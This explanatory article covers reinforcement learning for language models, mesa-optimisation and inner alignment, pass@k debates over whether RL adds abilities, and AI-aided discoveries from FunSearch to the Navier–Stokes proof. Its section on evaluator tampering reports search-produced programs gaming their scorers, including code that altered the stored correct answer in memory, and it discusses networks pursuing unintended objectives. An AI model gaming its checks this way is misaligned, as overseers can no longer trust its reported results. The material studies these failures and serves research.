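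Researchers are also applying program search to RL. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a language model edits the code of three standard algorithms, and the search keeps the versions that train agents best. It improved all three, and some agents completed tasks that the original code had failed on. The results are readable programs, so people can check what changed, which is much harder with a meta-network.

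### Networks that search without being asked to

VeLO optimises whatever loss the user gives it. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues consider a network that learns to optimise although nobody intended it to. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser and a network that runs its own optimisation a mesa-optimiser.

Hubinger and colleagues worry that the two searches may have different objectives, and they call the problem of making these objectives match inner alignment. A network that compares options needs a criterion for choosing between them. The designers never set this criterion directly, and training can keep any criterion that led to good scores, so in a new situation the network might search effectively for something the designers don't want. That would be a case of goal misgeneralisation in which the network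 itself is searching.

The argument raises two empirical questions: whether trained networks search internally, and what they search for. Chess offers some evidence on the first. The chess program Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with a separate search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. They found correlational and causal evidence that in many tactically complex positions its choice of move depends on internal information about later moves. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended this finding to positions up to seven moves ahead and found evidence that the network considers several possible lines of play. How much it did so varied greatly between positions.

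Looking ahead is only part of searching. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, and they could not describe the algorithm it uses. Cruz found evidence that the network represents several lines, which is closer to search, but this does not show that it evaluates each one and chooses the best. Chess may also favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, so these results cannot establish that language models work the same way.

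The chess studies also don't establish what objective the network's look-ahead serves. Its training rewarded good chess moves, and it produces them. To get evidence of a separate objective, researchers would need a test similar to moving the coin in CoinRun. They would have to find a position in which the network still looks several moves ahead, but towards something other than winning.

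## Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so everything it knew about Go came from RL. A language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text before RL begins, so it is much harder to tell what RL adds. RL raises scores in mathematics and programming, where a verifier can check each answer, but researchers disagree about why. Some think RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions, including novel ones, that its base model could already produce. They call this sharpening. Others think RL can also teach methods the base model lacks.

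### Counting many attempts

To test this, researchers let a model try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a pass@1 of 0.02 but a pass@256 of about 0.99, so it can solve the problem even though its first attempt usually fails.

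Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers generate n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the n are all wrong. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Putting p = 2/10 into the first formula instead gives about 0.49. On average, this shortcut underestimates pass@k.

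An invented example with two problems shows how pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, success per attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Problem B, success per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 1.5% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared how open models performed on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. The table shows one 7-billion-parameter model's results on 821 mathematics problems it had not trained on.

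| RL training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The two models also mostly solved the same problems. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

With so many attempts, a model could get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On AIME, they found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing also can't explain the similar results in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests.

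Further training doesn't have to narrow a model in this way. Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a small model trains on a stronger model's written reasoning. Distillation raised pass@k at every k they tried, because the stronger model's reasoning contained methods that the small one lacked.

The RL in these experiments may have been too short. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on problems ranging from mathematics to logic puzzles. To stop the model from settling on a narrow set of answers, they penalized its distance from a reference model (a KL penalty) and periodically reset the reference. First-attempt scores improved by 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the right answer format, because the starting model often put its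 answers in the wrong kind of brackets.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of this model with its starting model question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, which shares authors with the NVIDIA work. They allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a model that succeeds once in thousands of attempts may not do so again, but chance alone wouldn't produce more than three times as many losses as gains. On one type of hard graph-colouring puzzle, RL raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

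The two sides can read the same result differently. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a model with about a billion parameters through RL on school mathematics. The model's pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, and the paper concludes that the knowledge was already there. That is fair for the 94.5% of problems the model could solve before RL, but the rise is what we would expect if RL had also made a few new problems solvable.

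### Why RL can lose solutions

RL learns from attempts that the model generates, so it reinforces common solutions more often than rare ones. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method in 20% of attempts and by another in 5%. The first method gets four times as much reinforcement. As training continues, the second may almost disappear, even if it was the only one that worked on some other problem.

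Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most RL updates can't improve pass@256 at all. Raising p slightly improves pass@k in proportion to

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

With k = 256, this factor is 256 when p is zero but less than a trillionth when p is 1/8. Developers typically sample about eight attempts per problem at each step. If even one is correct, the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it mainly narrows the range of answers. In the experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

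Chen and colleagues also tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but pass@256 still fell because the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of other problems. A drop in pass@256 therefore doesn't show that RL taught the model nothing new.

The losses matter to anyone who searches for a solution by sampling many answers from a model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts help most on problems a model solves only occasionally. A user who takes the first answer will usually prefer the RL-trained model, but a user who can check hundreds of answers may be better off with the base model.

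### When every attempt fails

Both sides agree that RL has trouble with problems the model never solves. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates a group of G attempts at the same problem and gives each one a weight, called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε)

rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the reward.

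Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often a group contains both successes and failures:

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts is usable about 28% of the time. This falls to 0.16% if the model solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts.

This also applies to exploits, because RL can't reinforce a trick that the model never tries. Exploits are often easier to reach than real solutions, as the hallucination trick in NetHack was. On hard problems, the model may therefore earn its first reward from an exploit.

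The most direct remedy is to make more attempts. With 512 attempts per group, a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts gives a usable group 40% of the time, compared with 1.6% with 16. *BroRL* (2025) tried this on a version of the NVIDIA model that had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Training with 512 attempts raised its programming score by 1.48 points and continuing with 16 raised it by 0.74, both small gains.

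Another remedy is to use a form of RL that, unlike GRPO, can use groups in which every attempt failed. Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and gave each wrong attempt a fixed penalty without subtracting the group's average. Making the wrong answers less likely left more probability for answers the model hadn't tried, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both of the harder benchmarks.

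### Steps towards an unsolved problem

The strongest evidence for discovery comes from puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the sequence of colours on their tapes. One kind of machine removes a colour from the front of the tape, and another adds a colour to the end. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new programming language for the game and new families of puzzles, so a model could not have seen the solutions. In one family, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

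The starting model, which had 4 billion parameters and had already learned to follow instructions, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed. Its performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. The share of tests passed was a proxy, and a program could score fairly well on it without solving the puzzle.

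The team next used partial credit only as a warm-up before switching back to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate climbed suddenly, and by the end the model solved nearly all of them, including the 100 it had not trained on.

Training on easier puzzles about matching other colour patterns prepared the model for the target family without partial credit. Puzzles that treated colours as the digits of a number were about equally hard but did not help. In a harder family, the model found no complete solution even with partial credit.

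The learned skills also transferred unevenly. In separate experiments, the model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It solved 60% to 70% of new problems that combined skills it had practised separately, such as handling a moving box and handling gravity. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of insight, such as spotting a starting position that makes the motion repeat forever.

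*Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar limit in a controlled setting. It taught some models to reason only forwards from the given facts, some only backwards from the goal, and others both ways. RL then taught the models with both methods to choose the right one for each problem. The models with only one method made essentially no progress on problems that suited the other, because they had no better method for RL to select.

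Cai and colleagues gave models the missing steps directly. They ran each model 256 times per problem to find problems at or just beyond its limit, trained it on 20 to 43 solutions written by a teacher model, and then applied RL. They did this three times for each of five models. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed every attempt. The number of unsolved cases fell by only 188, so the trained models must also have failed 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

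This is weaker evidence for discovery than the Manufactoria result, because the teacher supplied some of the reasoning. The starting scores also look low. Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12% of the 2025 ones within 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-8B solved 68% of the problems from 2022 to 2025 with the same number of attempts. The prompt, answer format or length limit may have lowered the model's scores in the first study, and some of the improvement may come from overcoming these obstacles.

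### A few decisions in each answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact places where RL changes an answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, and tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The team then combined the two models. At each position, the program compared their most likely next tokens. If the tokens matched, it drew the next token at random from the base model's probabilities. If they differed, it used the RL model's most likely token. The tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, but the combination scored 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

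The answers still changed a lot, because the base model had to continue from every borrowed token. They averaged 6,217 tokens, of which about 250 were borrowed. This was nearly twice the base model's usual length and close to the RL model's.

Every mixed answer began with "Alright", as the RL model's answers usually did. Zhang and colleagues tried simpler changes to the base model to find out how much this opening mattered.

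| How the answer was produced | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, base model's own top choice at disagreements | 14.7% |
| RL model's top choice at disagreements | 18.4% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.5% |

One word recovered about a third of the gain, which supports the view that the base model had abilities it wasn't using. More than half of the gain came from later choices, and the base model's top choices at those points worked poorly in their place. The RL model writes "Wait" far more often than the base model, but inserting it by rule more than halved the score, so its placement matters.

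The team also tested sharpening directly. They sampled the base model's answers in proportion to their probability raised to the fourth power, which makes likely answers much more likely without training. On an easier benchmark, this recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RL in three pairs of models. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement. The sampling method often got stuck in repetition in long answers, so part of the failure may be technical. RL also uses information that this method lacks, since the verifier can strengthen a correct answer to which the base model gives a low probability. The experiment counts against the idea that RL only amplifies the base model's most likely answers, but RL may still be amplifying rare ones.

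A larger set of attempts showed that higher accuracy doesn't have to cost as much diversity.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| RL | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Mixture | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the mixture leads the RL model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0), but its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Choosing one model or the other for each whole answer, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, reached only 61.5%, so the benefit depends on combining the two models within an answer. More varied guessing probably doesn't explain the benefit, because the base model gave more distinct final answers than the mixture but solved fewer problems.

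Zhang and colleagues say these results do not establish that RL creates reasoning the base model could never produce. The results do show that the RL model's pass@256 understates what it learned, because its choices helped the base model solve problems that the RL model missed. The method is slow because both models have to run for every token.

### Can an ability be new if every text is possible?

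A language model gives every possible next token some probability above zero. In principle, the base model could therefore write any proof, including one that no person has found. If "new" meant "impossible before", RL could never teach anything new. (Many tests do exclude the least likely tokens, but that is a setting of the test and not a limit of the model.)

Wu and colleagues make the question testable by using a threshold. A problem counts as accessible if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt is above ε, a small number that the researcher sets. RL adds an ability if it moves problems from below the threshold to above it. A sensible ε depends on how many attempts a user can make, so an ability that is new for someone who can make a hundred attempts may not be new for someone who can make a million.

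Failures can only put an upper limit on the base model's chance. After n failures and no successes, one can be 95% confident that p is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. For 256 attempts, the limit is about 1.2%. A problem that moves from "unsolved" to "solved" in such a test may therefore have had a 1% chance all along. The Manufactoria result is much stronger because the whole family went unsolved. With 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, the starting model failed 12,800 times, so its average chance was probably below one in 4,000. After training, it solved nearly all of them.

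By any practical standard, that is a new ability for the model, but the solution isn't novel because the people who designed the puzzles knew how to solve them.

### What this implies for frontier models

These experiments used open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Frontier developers have far more computing power, which can allow more attempts per problem, longer training and more problems with partial credit. A stronger base model also occasionally solves harder problems, so fewer of its groups of attempts at a problem fail completely.

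Improvements can also build on each other. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate on one kind of step from 1% to 90%, and a harder problem needs three such steps. If the steps are independent, the model's chance of solving the problem rises from one in a million to 73%. The base model could already do each step occasionally, but it would need about a million attempts on average to solve the whole problem, which is usually impractical. Repeated sharpening can therefore produce new solutions, much as many small improvements took AlphaGo Zero beyond human play.

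The open models show that this doesn't happen automatically. The NVIDIA model trained for a long time on varied problems and still lost more questions than it gained. Two models with 14 billion parameters that Wu and colleagues also tested gained 8 and 16 questions and lost 23 each, although each had more than 400 unsolved questions it could have gained. Their losses were much smaller than the NVIDIA model's, but the models differed in training as well as size, so the comparison can't show that scale solves the problem.

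The negative results are evidence about particular training methods, so they don't establish a limit on RL in general. One clear success in the Manufactoria experiment is enough to show that RL can teach a method the starting model practically never used, though it can't show how often frontier training does so. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, but those systems combine a base model, RL and long searches, so their success doesn't show which part supplied the ability. A direct test would compare a frontier model with its own base model over thousands of attempts at the same problems. Outsiders usually can't run this test because developers rarely release the base versions of closed models.

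## How have AI systems made discoveries in mathematics and science?

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, made mathematical discoveries using a language model whose weights stayed fixed throughout. The model wrote about a million short programs. An evaluator program scored each one, and the best became examples for the model's next attempts. The discoveries came from this loop of proposal, verification and selection, so they don't depend on whether RL can give a model new abilities.

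### Building a cap set

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. The problem uses an n-dimensional grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2 and lines wrap around at the edges. Three different points are on a line exactly when their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every dimension. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one.

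In two dimensions, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule for cap sets, because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) add up to (3,3). The largest cap set in two dimensions has four points, but mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions. In eight dimensions, an exhaustive search would have to cover around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities.

The researchers wrote the evaluator and a skeleton program by hand. The skeleton starts with an empty set and keeps adding the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. They left one part for the language model to write, the function that gives each point its priority. The first version gave every point the same priority. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

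1. It picks two earlier priority functions from a database, favouring high scores and short code, and puts them into a prompt with the better one last.
2. The language model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards programs that take too long or produce an invalid set, and scores the rest by the size of their cap sets.
4. The new function joins the database, so later prompts can include it.

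FunSearch also divides the database into separate groups so that one early success can't dominate the search. Every four hours, it empties the worse half of the groups and restarts each with the best program from one of the remaining groups.

In eight dimensions, this search found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs found one this large. The result is easy to check without trusting the language model or knowing how it arrived at the function. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer just has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set.

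### A symmetry in the code

The largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, where C is an unknown constant no greater than 2.756. Mathematicians can prove lower bounds on C by constructing admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set in 12 dimensions that raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

The researchers then read the winning code. It grouped coordinates by the remainder of their position after division by 4, so 0, 4 and 8 formed one group, 1, 5 and 9 another, and so on. They checked the admissible set and found that rotating the values within any of these groups left the set unchanged, a symmetry nobody had asked for. The team guessed that larger sets might have it too, and changed the search to consider only symmetric ones. With far fewer possibilities to cover, FunSearch could work in up to 24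 dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, and more than four-fifths of it came after people had spotted the symmetry.

They could spot it because FunSearch produces programs, and the program that generates the 24-dimensional set of 237,984 vectors is only a few lines long. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the search works well partly because it favours short programs, an inductive bias that suits highly structured objects. Alex Novikov, a member of the team, told Dharna and colleagues that nobody had known whether the best cap sets had short descriptions. He had not expected so much success from a simple model with no advanced knowledge of the problem.

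### Tampering with the evaluator

The same loop also found faults in evaluators. Novikov describes programs that changed their own inputs, returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or triggered an edge case by returning identical vectors. In one case, the evaluator compared each program's output with a stored correct answer, and the search produced code that found this answer in memory and changed it to be easier to match.

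Novikov suspects that running a language model's code to judge it is especially prone to reward hacking, because running code can interfere with the system around it. The model's weights never changed during the search, so RL can't have taught it these tricks then. Selection was enough to produce them, because programs with inflated scores were more likely to appear in later prompts. A cap set leaves less room for such tampering as long as a separate program rechecks the finished list of points, because a list can't alter anything.

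### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. Its language model usually writes a program that searches for the desired object, rather than one that constructs it directly. The program starts from the best example so far and runs within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates.

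*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results from AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it on several, and fell short on others. Some of the known results can't be improved, so matching them was the best possible outcome.

Two related problems show how much the outcomes varied. A Kakeya set in a finite grid contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. For every point in the grid, a Nikodym set contains a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself.

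| Problem | What AlphaEvolve found | What people or other AI systems added |
|---|---|---|
| Kakeya sets, 3 dimensions | Slightly smaller sets than the best known | Deep Think, a reasoning system, proved their size, and AlphaProof turned one proof into a computer-checked one |
| Kakeya sets, 4 and 5 dimensions | Small refinements to the best known sets | Deep Think wrote proofs that were too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked them by hand |
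| Nikodym sets, 3 dimensions | A promising but complicated construction | The mathematician Terence Tao simplified it and beat the best known result |
| Nikodym sets, 2 dimensions | Worse sets than those already known | After a hint, AlphaEvolve matched the known result |

The hint in the last row gave a known result but no method. For certain grids of q by q points, mathematicians could already build a Nikodym set that leaves out about q^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve's first sets left out far fewer, roughly q log q. After the researchers told it that q^(3/2) was possible, it quickly found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually found several that matched the known result.

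Expert advice almost always improved AlphaEvolve's results, and subject experts did much better with the system than other users. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people using the system, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. These accounts may describe different parts of the work, since writing an evaluator that runs is much quicker than writing one that gives its highest scores only to answers the expert would accept.

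Georgiev and colleagues met this problem too, when AlphaEvolve's programs exploited gaps in the evaluator's tests. For example, suppose a function has to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator tests it only at certain points. The function cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between them, so it would pass a test at whole numbers alone.

The researchers concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were already within reach, but for which nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. But a combination of standard parts can contain an idea that surprises experts, as a physicist discovered a decade earlier.

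### A tenth dimension of entanglement

In 2014, Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments in quantum optics. It assembled virtual experiments at random from laboratory equipment such as lasers, crystals and beam splitters, and calculated the quantum state each would produce. Whenever an arrangement produced useful entanglement, the program added it to its list of parts so that later designs could build on it. The program used no neural network or language model.

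Entangled photons have linked properties. In Krenn's simplified explanation, the photons in a pair with three-dimensional entanglement are both red, both green or both blue. The program could use two crystals, each able to produce such a pair. Two pairs with three possibilities each give nine combinations, so Krenn expected at most nine dimensions from all four photons. A week later, the program had found an arrangement with ten dimensions.

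Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, and the quantum state combined both possibilities. The photons' paths also made them appear to have passed through both crystals. The photons' source became another property that could be entangled. The limit of nine came from Krenn's reasoning, not from the laws of optics in the simulator, so the search could exceed it.

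After days of discussion with his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn traced the program's technique to a famous experiment by Leonard Mandel's group in the early 1990s. Krenn hadn't known about the technique, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. The program had rediscovered an old idea and put it to a new use. Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that none of the people who published the resulting theory had invented its central idea; they had analysed what the computer found.

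The analysis also led Krenn's team to a link between these experiments and graph theory, the mathematics of networks. The team counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopaedia of number sequences listed the same numbers under graph theory. Physicists can now translate questions about these experiments into questions about networks, and several laboratories have observed effects that the translation predicted.

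### A known formula in a new place

Something similar happened in number theory in April 2026. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, so {4, 6, 9} is primitive but {3, 6} is not. For a primitive set A, mathematicians study the sum

f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a)

over all the numbers a in the set. In 1966, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is large, the sum can't be much more than 1, and that the excess shrinks to zero as the smallest number grows. Until 2026, the best limit anyone had proved was about 1.399.

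The conjecture is number 1196 in an online collection of problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt and got back a proof. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain the method as a random walk. Start with a large number n and divide it by a factor q, chosen with probability

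Λ(q) / log n

where Λ(q) is log p if q is a power of the prime p, and zero otherwise. From 12, the walk goes to 6 with probability log 2/log 12, or about 28%, to 3 with the same probability, and to 4 with probability log 3/log 12, or about 44%. These probabilities always add up to 1, because the values of Λ over the factors of n add up to log n. The walk then continues from the new number in the same way.

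Each number on the walk divides the one before it, so the walk can visit a primitive set at most once. The probabilities of visiting the set's members therefore add up to at most 1. With a suitable choice of starting numbers, the probability of visiting a large number a is very close to 1/(a log a). The sum f(A) is then almost the same as the sum of these probabilities, which gives the conjecture.

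Mathematicians already knew the formula behind the walk from related areas, but nobody had thought to apply it to this kind of question, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*. Earlier proofs in effect always divided by the largest prime factor, which takes 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. Tao told the magazine that people had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Alexeev and colleagues, who include Tao and Price, write that the method seems to have gone unnoticed since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935.

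This could have been luck, since people had given these models a great many Erdős problems and mostly reported the successes. A commenter pointed this out on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, the problem's page in the collection, and suggested running the model on the same problem again. The company Arb Research shared ten such runs, in which it had asked the model not to search the internet. Eight ended with a claimed proof. None of them used the same random walk as the original, but nearly all used some random chain of divisors.

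The model could therefore find this kind of argument fairly reliably. The repeat runs are evidence of how well it does on problem 1196, but people chose that problem for further study because the first attempt had worked. The model's success rate on open problems in general may be far lower.

### The last step of an unpopular method

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to the flow of a fluid. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can. In its solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards and grows longer and thinner. The vortex shrinks as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite.

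Romera-Paredes and colleagues had put theorem proving outside FunSearch's range because a proof offers no obvious partial credit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people helped guide AI agents' search for a proof. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, along with some easier problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, showing that a fluid without viscosity, which obeys the simpler Euler equations, can develop a singularity with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems, showed them the Euler solution, and passed useful insights between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents had started.

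The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent years on this strategy, which few others followed. According to Scientific American, most experts left the outside force out of the equations because they assumed it didn't affect whether a singularity could form. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa used the force to create one. Tao (2026) describes how their method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying waves to an existing flow. The larger flow amplifies each new wave exponentially until the wave dominates, and then the method adds the next. The new waves hardly affect the larger ones, which makes the process easier to control.

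Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the forces for infinitely many layers can add up to a rough one, which the prize problem doesn't allow. This was the remaining obstacle, and according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the AI-assisted teams overcame it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The AI contribution looks like a very hard final step in an approach that people had developed.

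Who took that step first is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year developing the same approach with AI models. They released a proof for the Euler equations with a smooth force the night before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI learned of their progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method, but that its Euler proof was very different.

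OpenAI acknowledges a rumour about a solved prize problem prompted its effort, but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. In its announcement, the company said it was unlikely, though not impossible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Live Science, OpenAI also says Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

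The dispute affects what we can conclude about AI from the result. If the agents had received the key idea, their achievement would be mainly technical. Even if they hadn't, OpenAI's researchers had learned from the rumour that a solution might be within reach. This is a little like the hint in the Nikodym experiment, except that the hint went to the AI system itself, whereas the rumour influenced how people used their computing power. Quanta reports an estimate from OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computation cost several million dollars, a large sum to risk on a problem that might have had no accessible solution.

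### Faster algorithms

AI systems also overturned some basic assumptions about computation. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. Under a similar hypothesis, finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places takes about n³ steps. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* by reducing the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened.

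The practical speedup is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than n², and the new method's overheads could easily outweigh that. The theoretical effect is much larger, because researchers had relied on these hypotheses to argue that many other problems have no substantially faster algorithms. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved another such assumption, the exponential time hypothesis.

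In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song gave an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Whether such an algorithm exists had been an open question for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result. Their statement establishes where the ideas came from but not whether they were new, since an AI system can also apply a known tool in a new place, as problem 1196 shows.

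### What a proof checker settles

Long AI-written proofs would be hard to trust if people had to check every line. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a person or an AI system write out definitions, a theorem and a proof in full detail. A program then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. If the check succeeds, the theorem follows from the definitions, no matter how the proof was found. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verify it.

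People still have to confirm that the formal theorem is the one they meant. Suppose someone defines a primitive set in Lean as one in which no member divides any member, and forgets to say "any *other* member". Every whole number divides itself, so only the empty set would qualify. The conjecture about large primitive sets would then have a one-line proof, because the sum over an empty set is zero. Lean would accept this proof, but it would exploit the faulty definition without proving the intended conjecture.

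The official Navier–Stokes prize problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that smooth flows always stay smooth when no outside force acts, and the other two say that a flow can break down when a smooth force is allowed. OpenAI proved the last two, which resolves the prize problem as written. It didn't settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force, which is the version of the problem most experts had been stating.

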